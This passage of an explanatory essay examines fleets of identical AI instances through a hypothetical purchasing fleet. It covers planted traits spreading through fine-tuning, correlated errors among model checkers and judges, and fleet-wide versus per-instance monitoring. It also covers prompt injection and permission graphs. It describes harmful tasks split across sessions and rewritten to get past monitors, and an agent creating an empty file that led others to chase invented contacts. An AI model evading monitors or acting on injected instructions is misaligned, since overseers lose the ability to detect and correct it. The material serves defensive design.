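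That is reassuring for accidental transfer in general, but less so for a fleet. A company is likely to use the same standing instructions in training and in daily work, and the effect was usually strongest when the two matched. Suppose engineering's purchasing instances have instructions to put speed first, and the company trains an adapter for all 40 instances on those instances' order summaries. A preference for speed could then spread even if no summary mentions it, though nobody has shown this happening in a working fleet. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that filtering the data did not dependably stop traits planted on purpose, even when teacher and student came from different companies.

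### Alike without contact

Instances of one model resemble each other before any update, because they start with the same weights. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a city. When the task was to give the same answer as an unseen partner, two copies of a model matched 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for two people. When the task was to give a different answer, copies still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. Telling the models that the partner was an identical copy had little effect. They gave different answers more often when they first wrote a long list of answers and then picked one at random.

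*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often coordinated without communication at least as well as people, though they did worse where the obvious choice depended on culture. Groups from one model family agreed more than mixed groups. More reasoning did not help, and one model's long deliberations often ended with the first option on the list. Much of the agreement may therefore come from shared habits rather than from predicting what the other copy will do. This would also fit the cat-and-dog game, in which copies of GPT-5.2 failed to agree on a code. A shared habit is enough for two copies to name the same city, but a code needs a different signal for each animal.

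If several purchasing instances each need a part urgently, they may all choose the same supplier and exhaust its stock. An overseer can't conclude from the identical orders that the instances communicated.

### Shared mistakes

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

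*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Nine models used as judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model, judging without an answer key, marked a small Qwen model correct 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

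Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence bears on another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)).

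The cost to a company is easiest to see with two checkers. Suppose each misses a proportion *p* of faults and their misses have correlation *φ*. This correlation is the amount by which they miss faults together more often than chance predicts, divided by the largest amount possible:

*φ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))*

Rearranging gives

*P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p)*

If two checkers each miss 10 percent of faulty orders (*p* = 0.1) and their misses are independent, both miss 1 percent of them. If their misses are correlated at *φ* = 0.5, that rate rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. In a batch of 1,000 faulty orders, 55 get through on average instead of 10.

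| Correlation | Faults both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's panel) | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.56 (three frontier judges) | 6.0% | 40% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The correlations come from judging tasks, so the middle rows only suggest what might happen with purchase orders. They still show why a second checker's accuracy is a poor guide to its value. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and smaller open models. If the second checker missed a third of all faults but had that correlation with the first, about 4.3 percent of faults would get past both, fewer than would get past two strong checkers with a correlation of 0.56. The weaker checker would probably also flag many good orders, so the company would need someone to sort through them.

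Human checkers are not independent of one another either. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) compared programs that models and people wrote for the same specifications. The models' programs tended to fail together, but less than the people's programs did. Pairing a model's program with a person's improved reliability by a factor of about 2 to 15, depending on the task.

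### What separate memories can achieve

A checker without access to the shared store, like the 41st instance suggested earlier, avoids the store's mistakes but not those that come from the weights. If an instance that places orders misreads an ambiguous clause in a supplier's contract, a second instance of the same model may misread it the same way.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error in six fairly small open models that answer questions about medical images. Although each model checked answers in a fresh context, the models accepted 71 percent of the wrong ones on average. After adjustment for how lenient each model was, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model itself had produced it. Even when a model retried a question it had got wrong and couldn't see its first answer, it repeated the error or gave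 a compatible one in 79 percent of cases. Medical images are unusually hard for these models, so the rates would probably be lower for purchase orders.

A change of model can help, although the evidence is thinner. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude had produced. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from the second reviewer being better, rather than just different. Song also found no significant difference between Claude's reviews in a fresh session and its reviews in the session that produced the work.

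A checker with the same weights can still be useful if it does a different job. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that such a checker can look up a source or recalculate a figure that the first instance took for granted, and can concentrate on one claim at a time. Jin and colleagues made their models turn each answer into a small visual test, record what the image showed without seeing the proposed answer, and only then decide whether to accept it. This cut false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. A purchasing checker should therefore compare the price with the contract and the quantity with the stock count, instead of reading the order and judging whether it looks right.

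### Safeguards for weights

A company has to control which weights each instance loads, because access rules for files don't control what an update carries. With LoRA, a developer can keep one set of original weights, *W₀*, and train a separate adapter for each customer, loading it only for that customer's instances. What the model learns from one customer's orders then stays out of another's instances, as long as the developer also keeps the training data separate. The adapter still spreads every lesson to all the customer's instances that use it. Separate adapters also don't remove the original model's mistakes, since all the customers share *W₀*. Cursor has been exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, mainly because their coding patterns differ.

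Versioned releases make it possible to undo and investigate updates. The developer gives each set of weights a fixed identifier, keeps the old sets and their training data, and records the identifier in every session's log. If the fleet starts overpaying for delivery on a Tuesday, a reviewer can check whether the developer released new weights that day and run the same orders on the previous version.

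Frequent releases make earlier tests less informative about the current model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is "loss of certification", because benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular set of weights. At Cursor's fastest release pace for Composer, a week-long review would describe a model more than 30 versions old by the time it was finished. A developer that wants such reviews to stay valid has to release less often or decide in advance which changes are large enough to require a new one.

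Automatic tests can keep up with a five-hour cycle, but they find only the problems someone thought to test for. The results on subliminal learning suggest that the tests should run under the same standing instructions the fleet uses. The student that mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers would have passed a test under the Qwen instructions. The company could then give the new weights to two of its 40 instances for a few days and compare their orders with the others' before updating the rest. If those two suddenly preferred express delivery, the other 38 would still be running the old weights.

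## Should monitoring follow each instance or the whole fleet?

Testing new weights on two of the 40 purchasing instances helps only if someone compares their orders with those of the other 38. A monitor assigned to one instance can't compare them because it has the record of only one session, with the instructions, the messages and every tool call. That is enough to stop an order for the wrong part, or an email with a password in it, before it goes out, but some failures leave nothing unusual in any single record.

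### What one record leaves out

Suppose one instance promises a supplier that the company will buy all its bearings from them this quarter, and another instance, working for a different factory in the same company, orders bearings from a rival. Each instance's record shows competent purchasing. Only someone who has both records can notice that the company has broken its promise.

One instance's record also can't show where a claim in shared memory came from. If an ordering instance pays for express service because of a note in that memory, its record includes the note but not the supplier's email that the note was based on.

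The hardest case is a harmful task divided into harmless-looking parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines the difference formally. Let *c₁* to *cₜ* be the contents of the messages so far, and *H* the set of harmful intents. Harm is direct if a single message entails one of them:

*∃ i ≤ t, ∃ h ∈ H: cᵢ ⊨ h*

In a divided task no single message does this, but some subset *S* of the messages does so jointly:

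*∃ S ⊆ {1, …, t}, ∃ h ∈ H: {cᵢ : i ∈ S} ⊨ h*

Nobody can list *H* in advance, and 40 messages have about a trillion possible subsets. A monitor can't test every subset, so it has to estimate which messages belong together.

The same structure can arise without bad intent, as when one instance's note led another to reveal the company's price limit. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites a deliberate case, in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of recruitment. Help with a job application is an ordinary request, so the provider had to compare many users' activity to find these applicants. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that had divided its work in this way. According to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the approach has since spread to every class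 of attacker its team investigated.

A monitor that watches only one session may still catch a harmful task that has been split into parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that an agent often takes a harmful preparatory step, such as obtaining credentials, well before it receives the last part.

### Adding up weak signals

Whether a fleet-wide monitor does better depends on how a fault is spread among the instances. Suppose the company gives each instance a daily score for how unusual its activity is, measured in standard deviations from normal. On an ordinary day the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and a monitor raises an alarm if its instance scores above 3. One instance does so by chance with probability 0.00135. If the 40 scores are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

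*1 − (1 − 0.00135)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.053*

Forty separate monitors therefore raise a false alarm on about 5 percent of days, or once every 19 days.

The company could instead add up the scores and compare the total with its own standard deviation. Let *n* be the number of instances, *δ* the amount by which every instance's average score has shifted, and *ρ* the correlation between any two scores. The total shifts by *nδ*. Its variance is the sum of *n* variances of 1 and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρ*:

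*n + n(n − 1)ρ = n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Dividing the shift by the square root of the variance gives the expected pooled score:

*nδ / √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)) = δ√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Suppose new weights make all 40 instances slightly careless and raise every score by 0.5. No single instance stands out, but if the scores are independent, the expected pooled score is 0.5 × √40 = 3.16, which is above the threshold. Now suppose one instance goes badly wrong and its score rises by 4, while the others stay normal. It stands out on its own, but the pooled score is only 4/√40 = 0.63. Actual scores vary around these averages, so neither method is certain to raise the alarm:

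| What has happened | Chance that at least one of 40 separate monitors raises an alarm | Chance that the pooled monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| All 40 shift by 0.5 | 22% | 56% |
| One shifts by 4 | 85% | 0.9% |

The 22 percent overstates how much separate monitors can do about a shift that affects all instances. Each alarm points to one instance that is no worse than the rest, so a reviewer who examines only that instance would probably dismiss the alarm as false.

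The separate monitors succeed partly because they are allowed more false alarms than the pooled monitor. To match the pooled monitor's false alarm rate, the company would have to raise their threshold to almost 4, and they would then catch the one bad instance only about half the time. If the company instead runs both methods at a threshold of 3, the pooled monitor adds only slightly more than 0.1 percentage points to the daily rate of false alarms.

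Correlation weakens the pooled monitor considerably. Instances with the same weights tend to err together, so their scores are probably correlated. With a correlation of only 0.1, the expected pooled score for the common shift falls from 3.16 to 3.16/√4.9, or about 1.4, and the chance of an alarm falls from 56 to 6 percent. A larger fleet would barely help. As *n* grows, the expected score approaches *δ*/√*ρ*, which is 1.58 here, so it would stay below the threshold of 3 even with a million instances. If the company ignored the correlation and still divided the total by √40, the score would average 3.16 after the shift, but it would also exceed 3 on about 9 percent of ordinary days.

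Collecting scores over more days helps even when adding instances does not. If whatever makes the scores rise and fall together changes independently from day to day, adding up five days of scores multiplies the expected score by √5, to 3.2. The company can also correct for causes it can measure, such as a busy end of the month. But it should not correct by comparing each instance with the fleet's average, because that would remove any shift that all 40 instances share.

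### Three designs

Real monitors read text, which is more complex than a daily score, and they have to select which text to read. The company could organise them in three ways.

| Design | Reads | Produces | Costs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor per instance | One session, while it runs | A score or a block for one action | A check on every action | Anything that takes two sessions to notice |
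| Joined log | The records of all sessions | Alerts about groups of sessions | Storage, further model use and reviewers' time | Weak evidence among ordinary work, and events outside the log |
| Watch on shared writes | Each new or changed note, with its author and source | Approval, a warning label or a hold | A short delay before others can read the note | Actions that never involve the store, and correct notes that a reader misapplies |

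Anthropic monitors each instance in ordinary conversations. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers, which are models that each detect a specific kind of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation, and because they work in real time, they can act before harm is done.

Monitoring each instance separately works well when the evidence is in one place. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard monitor caught essentially all the attacks that stayed within one context, with false alarms in 5 percent of sessions. When the researchers divided a task among agents that each had a narrow part, the agents could take more than twice as many actions before the monitor flagged them.

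### Joining the logs

A joined log first requires records that fit together. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute describe *execution-chain logging*, which covers each agent's actions, the messages it hands over, changes of state, intermediate outputs and the relevant context, so that an investigator can reconstruct the sequence that led to a failure. They recommend recording what each agent inferred from a message as well as what it received. For the supplier's email, the log would then show that the instance turned a request into a rule.

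Someone still has to read the log, and giving all of it to a model works less well than one might expect. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* on 26 simulated attacks, each spread over 20 to 40 sessions, using three readers that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session separately, another received the whole log at once, and the third received up to 50 messages that a ranking program had selected as the most unusual. Another model then rewrote 113 suspicious sessions to get them past the reader that judged sessions separately, and succeeded with 90.

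| Reader | Attacks caught before rewriting (of 26) | Attacks caught after rewriting (of 26) | False alarms on difficult harmless cases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| Whole log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| Selected messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

After the rewriting, the reader with the whole log did no better than the one that judged sessions separately. It caught five attacks that the other missed, and missed six that the other caught. The log never took up more than 15 percent of the model's context window, so lack of room can't explain the misses. Azarafrooz attributes them to dilution, meaning that a large amount of ordinary work outweighs a few suspicious sessions, much as 39 normal scores hide a single high one in the pooled total.

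The rewriting targeted the first reader, so that reader's drop is not surprising. The third reader also had its own instructions, which may account for part of its lead. The study used 26 attacks and one family of models, so it is better evidence that the readers fail on different cases than that any one of them is best.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that selects messages while agents are running. For each request, it works as follows:

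1. A standard monitor scores how suspicious the request is.
2. The software turns the request and its context into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to a cluster of similar earlier requests, including those from other accounts.
3. It adds up the highest suspicion scores in the cluster.
4. If the total passes a threshold, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the most suspicious contexts together and decides whether to refuse the request.

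Adding only the highest scores is a compromise between the two methods in the calculation above. Several moderate signals can together trigger a review, and the many harmless requests in a cluster don't obscure them.

The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8 percent of attacks and refused something in 1.47 percent of benign conversations. A standard monitor with the same rate of wrong refusals caught 55 percent. With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87 percent and the standard one 75 percent, at similar rates of wrong refusals. About 99 percent of requests had almost no extra delay because the final step rarely runs. But one simulated stream had 27,200 benign conversations, and a rate of 1.47 percent would mean wrong refusals in about 400 of them.

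Six people who knew how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it. They found that differently worded parts of one attack could fall into separate clusters, and that ambiguous old examples could linger and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response but don't claim to have solved the problem. A company watching its own fleet has an easier task in one respect, because it already knows which 40 instances belong together and can log which notes passed between them, whereas this monitor has to infer the connections from similar wording.

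### Summaries of summaries

Summaries are another way to fit many sessions into one reading. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitored a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries in one context and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, grades the potential harm and cites representative interactions. A human reviewer reads the report and, if it seems to show a violation, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

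The method can detect harm that exists only in aggregate. For example, clicking a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with large numbers of fake clicks. It can also catch harms that its instructions do not explicitly cover, such as, in one case, attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Anthropic's staff judged 96 percent of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to assess harm. The second-stage reports are harder to check because they contain broader inferences, and Sumers and colleagues give no comparable figure for them. In an outside test, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that the method improved monitoring and the gain was larger with a newer model.

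A summariser can drop the one detail that would have connected two sessions. In the bearings example, a summary such as "agreed terms with a supplier" would be accurate but still hide the broken promise. Anthropic usually grouped interactions by user, so work divided among several accounts would have been spread over several reports.

Anthropic's later work also joins records across accounts. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of a customer's traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, but does not specify whether they use hierarchical summaries. Anthropic has also extended after-the-fact monitoring of its own staff's agents to most internal use of its frontier models, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

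### Watching the shared store

A monitor that checks only the notes instances save to shared memory has much less to read than one that follows a joined log of all their actions. If each of the 40 purchasing instances takes 250 actions and saves two notes a day, the monitor reads 80 notes instead of 10,000 actions. It can also hold a note back before any other instance opens it.

The best illustration is a failure in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them there were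 none.

It is reasonable for an agent to search for a list after finding a file named after it, so the agent's own record would raise little suspicion. The strange event was the creation of an empty file with no source behind it. Reid and colleagues argue that a readable record of changes to the shared files would have exposed this. They made that judgement afterwards about one case, and there is less evidence for this design than for joined logs. But companies already use something like it for code. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) separately from monitoring of its coding agent.

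To judge a note, the monitor needs to see what the note was based on, such as the email that limited the Thursday deliveries to one month. The monitor therefore has to read part of the session that produced the note, which adds to its work.

A write monitor also covers only the places someone thought to include. Azarafrooz points out that a database entry, a queue of scheduled jobs or a setting that the next agent reads can carry information between sessions, as a memory store does. The agents' work plans in the Barcelona repository were another channel of this kind.

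### Privacy, volume and blame

Fleet-wide monitoring combines information that people gave to separate instances for separate purposes. This has become a commercial problem for AI providers because many businesses buy access on the condition of *zero data retention*. Under this condition, the provider discards prompts and responses after processing them, so it can't compare one day's sessions with the next day's.

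OpenAI and Anthropic agree that checking each interaction alone is no longer enough, but they have disagreed about whether the provider must keep the data. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with its Fable 5 model. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said it expected the policy to be unpopular and to put business at risk, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Monitoring can protect customers as well as restrict them. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account against that customer, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across requests.

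OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes a different arrangement. Automated systems look for patterns across interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's *Your data* now lists this service as an option, although OpenAI still keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in September, customers can also hold the records themselves, and alerts go to their own staff for review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that this leaves the customer to staff the alert queue.

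These arrangements keep the provider's employees from reading the records, but they don't ensure privacy within the customer's company. A joined log of the purchasing fleet would contain the driver's hospital appointments, which the company's reviewers could read. Summaries need protection too, which is why Anthropic gives them the same access controls as the original text. The company should also keep the log away from the instances, or the log will become another store they share. But the pooled calculation needs only 40 numbers a day, so the company can leave the text in place unless an alarm goes off.

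The volume of messages is a harder objection. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem sent far more messages than people could read during the run. Reid and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers start trusting whatever the system produces and approve requests by reflex. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it, and planting known errors to measure how many reviewers catch. Clustering and summarizing messages reduces the reading, but reviewers then depend on software to choose what they see.

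Monitoring each instance separately can also overload reviewers. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a workflow in which five agents turn one operation into five approval requests, none of which shows the whole operation. Monitoring the agents together could replace these with a single request that shows all of it.

The last objection is that a fleet-wide alarm doesn't identify a culprit. A company can mostly answer this by keeping each instance's entries distinguishable in the joined log, so that a reviewer can trace the alarm to the sessions behind it. Reid and colleagues distinguish failures where the record is incomplete, failures where the decisive step is hard to pick out, and failures where many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better logs help with the first two, but in the third there is no single culprit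 to find, because the whole set of agents caused the harm.

When the whole fleet has shifted, looking for a single faulty instance can mislead. The highest of 40 standard normal scores is about 2.2 on average, so if every instance has shifted by 0.5, the top one will score about 2.7 on average and appear to be the source of the problem. Stopping it would leave 39 others with the same fault. The reviewer should first check what all 40 have in common, such as a new note in the shared memory or the weights the developer released the night before.

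## Should permission limits apply to each instance or to the total?

A permission limit can stop a bad order even if no monitor notices anything wrong. But limiting each instance may leave the fleet with far more freedom than anyone intended. Suppose the company lets all 40 purchasing instances place orders, and each can spend $500 a day without human approval. Together they can spend $20,000 in a day without any instance exceeding its limit. Perhaps nobody at the company decided that this total was acceptable.

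The fleet can also get around the approval step by accident. If a factory needs $1,500 worth of bearings, a single order would go to a person for approval, but three instances could each order a third of them without approval.

### One cap for the whole fleet

The company could instead set one daily cap that counts every order. Suppose each instance's spending averages $200 a day with a standard deviation of $100, and the company wants caps that ordinary work rarely reaches. Three standard deviations above the average is a reasonable choice, which for one instance gives

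*200 + 3 × 100 = $500*

If the 40 amounts are independent, the total averages $8,000, but its standard deviation is only 100√40, or about $632. The same rule then gives a shared cap of

*8,000 + 3 × 632 ≈ $9,900*

A shared cap lets the fleet do its ordinary work with half the exposure, because instances with little to buy offset those with a lot. If spending follows a normal distribution, the shared cap also interrupts work on only about 0.1 percent of days, compared with 5 percent for separate caps. These match the false alarm rates of the pooled and separate monitors. The reduction in exposure is smaller if the instances tend to spend more on the same days. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises to $1,400 and the shared cap has to be $12,200.

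A shared cap has drawbacks too. If a faulty instance kept placing $500 orders, only $400 of the $9,900 would be left after 19 of them. The other 39 instances would then have to wait for a person or for the next day, even if their orders were urgent. The cap also needs a single, current count of spending. If $600 remains and two instances check the balance at the same moment, both may place a $500 order. To prevent this, the ordering system has to reserve the money before an order goes out, so every purchase depends on one piece of software.

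The company can reduce the first problem by also limiting each instance. The shared cap already controls the total, so this limit can be looser. At $1,000 per instance, one faulty instance could use only about a tenth of the shared cap. If new weights made all 40 overspend, the shared cap would still stop them at $9,900.

### Whose positions count together

The company still has to decide which instances should share a cap. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has dealt with a similar problem. It limits the speculative position that one trader may hold in commodities such as sugar and natural gas. A trader could evade the limit by using several accounts, so the regulations specify which accounts to add together.

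The current version of *Limits on Positions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a trader to add up the positions in all accounts whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10 percent. People who trade under an agreement count as one person, even if the agreement is only implied. The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) explains that a stake below 10 percent generally gives an investor neither control over trading nor an indirect way to build a large position.

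Traders with the same owner can still count separately if they are independent enough. An owner can leave out the positions of a company it partly or wholly owns if the two meet five conditions and the owner files a notice. The purchasing fleet would fail at least three of those conditions.

| Condition for counting separately | In the purchasing fleet |
|---|---|
| Neither trader knows the other's trading decisions | Fails, because any instance can read about the others' orders in the store |
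| They use separately developed, independent trading systems | Fails, because all 40 run on one model |
| Written procedures and security arrangements keep each from getting data on the other's trades | Fails, because all 40 have access to the store |
| They share no employees who control trading decisions | Depends on who directs the instances |
| Their risk systems do not reveal one's trades or strategy to the people who make the other's decisions | Depends on how much the shared cap reveals about other instances' orders |

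In 2013 the CFTC proposed giving ownership more weight by making majority owners apply for permission case by case, but under the current text even they only have to file a notice. A separate US regulation on Treasury securities, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also depends on what traders know. It lets part of a group report its positions separately if it certifies that it has procedures against exchanging information about positions and strategies with the rest.

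Even if an exemption would otherwise apply, a person who controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must add up their positions. AI instances with the same weights and instructions would probably fall under this provision. But CFTC staff have largely suspended it. *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that staff will not recommend enforcement over identical strategies unless a trader willfully circumvents the limits. The relief lasts until new rules take effect. According to the CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026), it still applied in April 2026, and traders were not submitting the reports that the regulation describes.

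The comparison with purchasing fails on one point, because the two limits have different purposes. The CFTC wants to protect a market from excessive speculation, and two traders who don't know each other's positions are less likely to use them as a single position. The purchasing company loses $20,000 whether or not the instances knew about each other's orders, and its limit is there to prevent that loss. It should therefore put all 40 under one spending cap, even if it isolates them completely.

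The commodity rules also assume that traders who cannot exchange information will usually make different decisions. But copies of a model may all choose the same supplier without any contact. The requirement for separately developed systems addresses this, whereas hiding the instances' orders from one another would not.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Some permissions aren't amounts that can be added up and capped. Reading suppliers' emails, reading private records, and writing to people outside the company are each routine permissions, but an agent with all three can leak the records. The danger comes from *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was only supposed to read. An email could lead the agent to send private information to a stranger.

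Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit on such combinations. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **U:** it processes untrusted input.
- **P:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta labels the three properties A, B and C. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation". In Meta's example, the developer of an email assistant could let it read messages only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or have a person check each draft to a new recipient. An agent may also change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then permanently give up outside communication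 before it opens internal systems.

The original diagram of the rule described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labelled every pair of properties "Safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, the programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) objected that untrusted input and the ability to change things can cause harm together even without private data. For instance, an injected instruction could make an agent place a bad order. Meta has since revised the diagram and now calls the rule a supplement to principles such as giving each agent only the access it needs. Meta also notes that the rule does not cover agents' ordinary mistakes.

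In the purchasing fleet, the instances that read email have U, those that read private records have P, and those that place orders have C. Meta's wording is ambiguous about whether saving a note counts as changing something. Even if it does, the email readers and the records readers have only two properties each, so every instance is within the limit.

But the shared memory store can combine the three properties in one instance. An email reader can save a supplier's text, a records reader can save the highest price the company would pay, and an ordering instance can open both notes before it writes to the supplier. Meta's rule applies to a session and treats a new session, with an empty context, as a fresh start. With a memory store, though, a new session can load what an earlier one saved.

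Individual checks can miss the behaviour of the whole in systems other than memory stores too. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an agent connected to two tool services, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files. A malicious web page could lead the agent to use them together to leak a file, although each action would look valid by itself. *AgentRFC* (2026) finds that when the protocols that connect agents share infrastructure, security properties that each protocol has separately can fail. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes the general point that even proving each agent safe would not establish what the agents can compute as a group.

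### Following the arrows

A company can check its fleet for such combinations by drawing a graph. Each instance is a point, and an arrow runs from one instance to another if the first can write something the second can read. The fleet's *effective permissions* are everything its instances can do together by passing information along the arrows.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), named after a secure operating-system kernel, uses a graph to apply the Rule of Two to a team. Let *R(U)* be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach. It contains every agent that reads such text directly and every agent that can be reached from one of them by following arrows. *R(P)* is the same set for private data, and *C* contains the agents that can act on the outside world. The team breaks the rule if

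*R(U) ∩ R(P) ∩ C ≠ ∅*

In words, at least one agent that can act is within reach of both untrusted text and private data.

The purchasing fleet needs only three points, one for each group, because the members of a group have the same access. All three groups can read and write the store, so arrows connect every pair in both directions. Untrusted text from the email readers and private data from the records readers can therefore reach every group. The ordering instances are in all three sets, so the fleet breaks the rule.

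Each group can both read and write the store, so the company could remove any one of six permissions, but only three of those removals would break the path.

| Permission removed | Untrusted text reaches | Private data reaches | Do ordering instances still combine all three properties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email readers can't read the store | Everyone | Records readers, ordering instances | Yes |
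| **Email readers can't write to it** | Email readers | Everyone | **No** |
| Records readers can't read it | Email readers, ordering instances | Everyone | Yes |
| **Records readers can't write to it** | Everyone | Records readers | **No** |
| **Ordering instances can't read it** | Email readers, records readers | Email readers, records readers | **No** |
| Ordering instances can't write to it | Everyone | Everyone | Yes |

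The three successful changes have different drawbacks. If the instances that read company records can't write to the store, the ordering instances get no budgets or contract terms. They can still act on a supplier's text, which is the combination Willison criticised, and the supplier's request for express service would get through. If the ordering instances can't read the store, they get neither budgets nor delivery days. Stopping the email readers from writing to the store seems best for this fleet, because the ordering instances keep the company's own information and lose only what suppliers wrote.

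They do need some of what suppliers wrote, such as delivery days. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, the repaired team uses ordinary software to extract fixed fields from incoming messages, and no model reads the rest. The purchasing company could extract the supplier's name, the delivery day and the date that arrangement ends. The request for express service and the driver's hospital appointments have no field, so they wouldn't be passed on. A supplier could still give a false delivery day, but a field that accepts only the names of weekdays can't carry an instruction.

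A cut works only if it closes every route. Suppose the email readers can no longer write to the store but still save attachments in a folder that the records readers open. A supplier's text could then pass through the folder to the records readers, and from them through the store to the ordering instances, even though no arrow connects the email readers directly to the ordering instances. The original path would also stay open if even one email reader could still write to the store.

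This cut also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, like the earlier one in which an instance told a supplier the highest price the company would pay. To prevent that, the company would have to withhold the figure from instances that write to suppliers.

An arrow from one instance to another means only that information could pass between them. If 40 instances read and write to one store, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 arrows, and most will never carry anything harmful. They still matter because, according to *Always-On Agents*, shared memory can carry one agent's authority or one user's private facts where they don't belong.

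### Logins with the wrong owner

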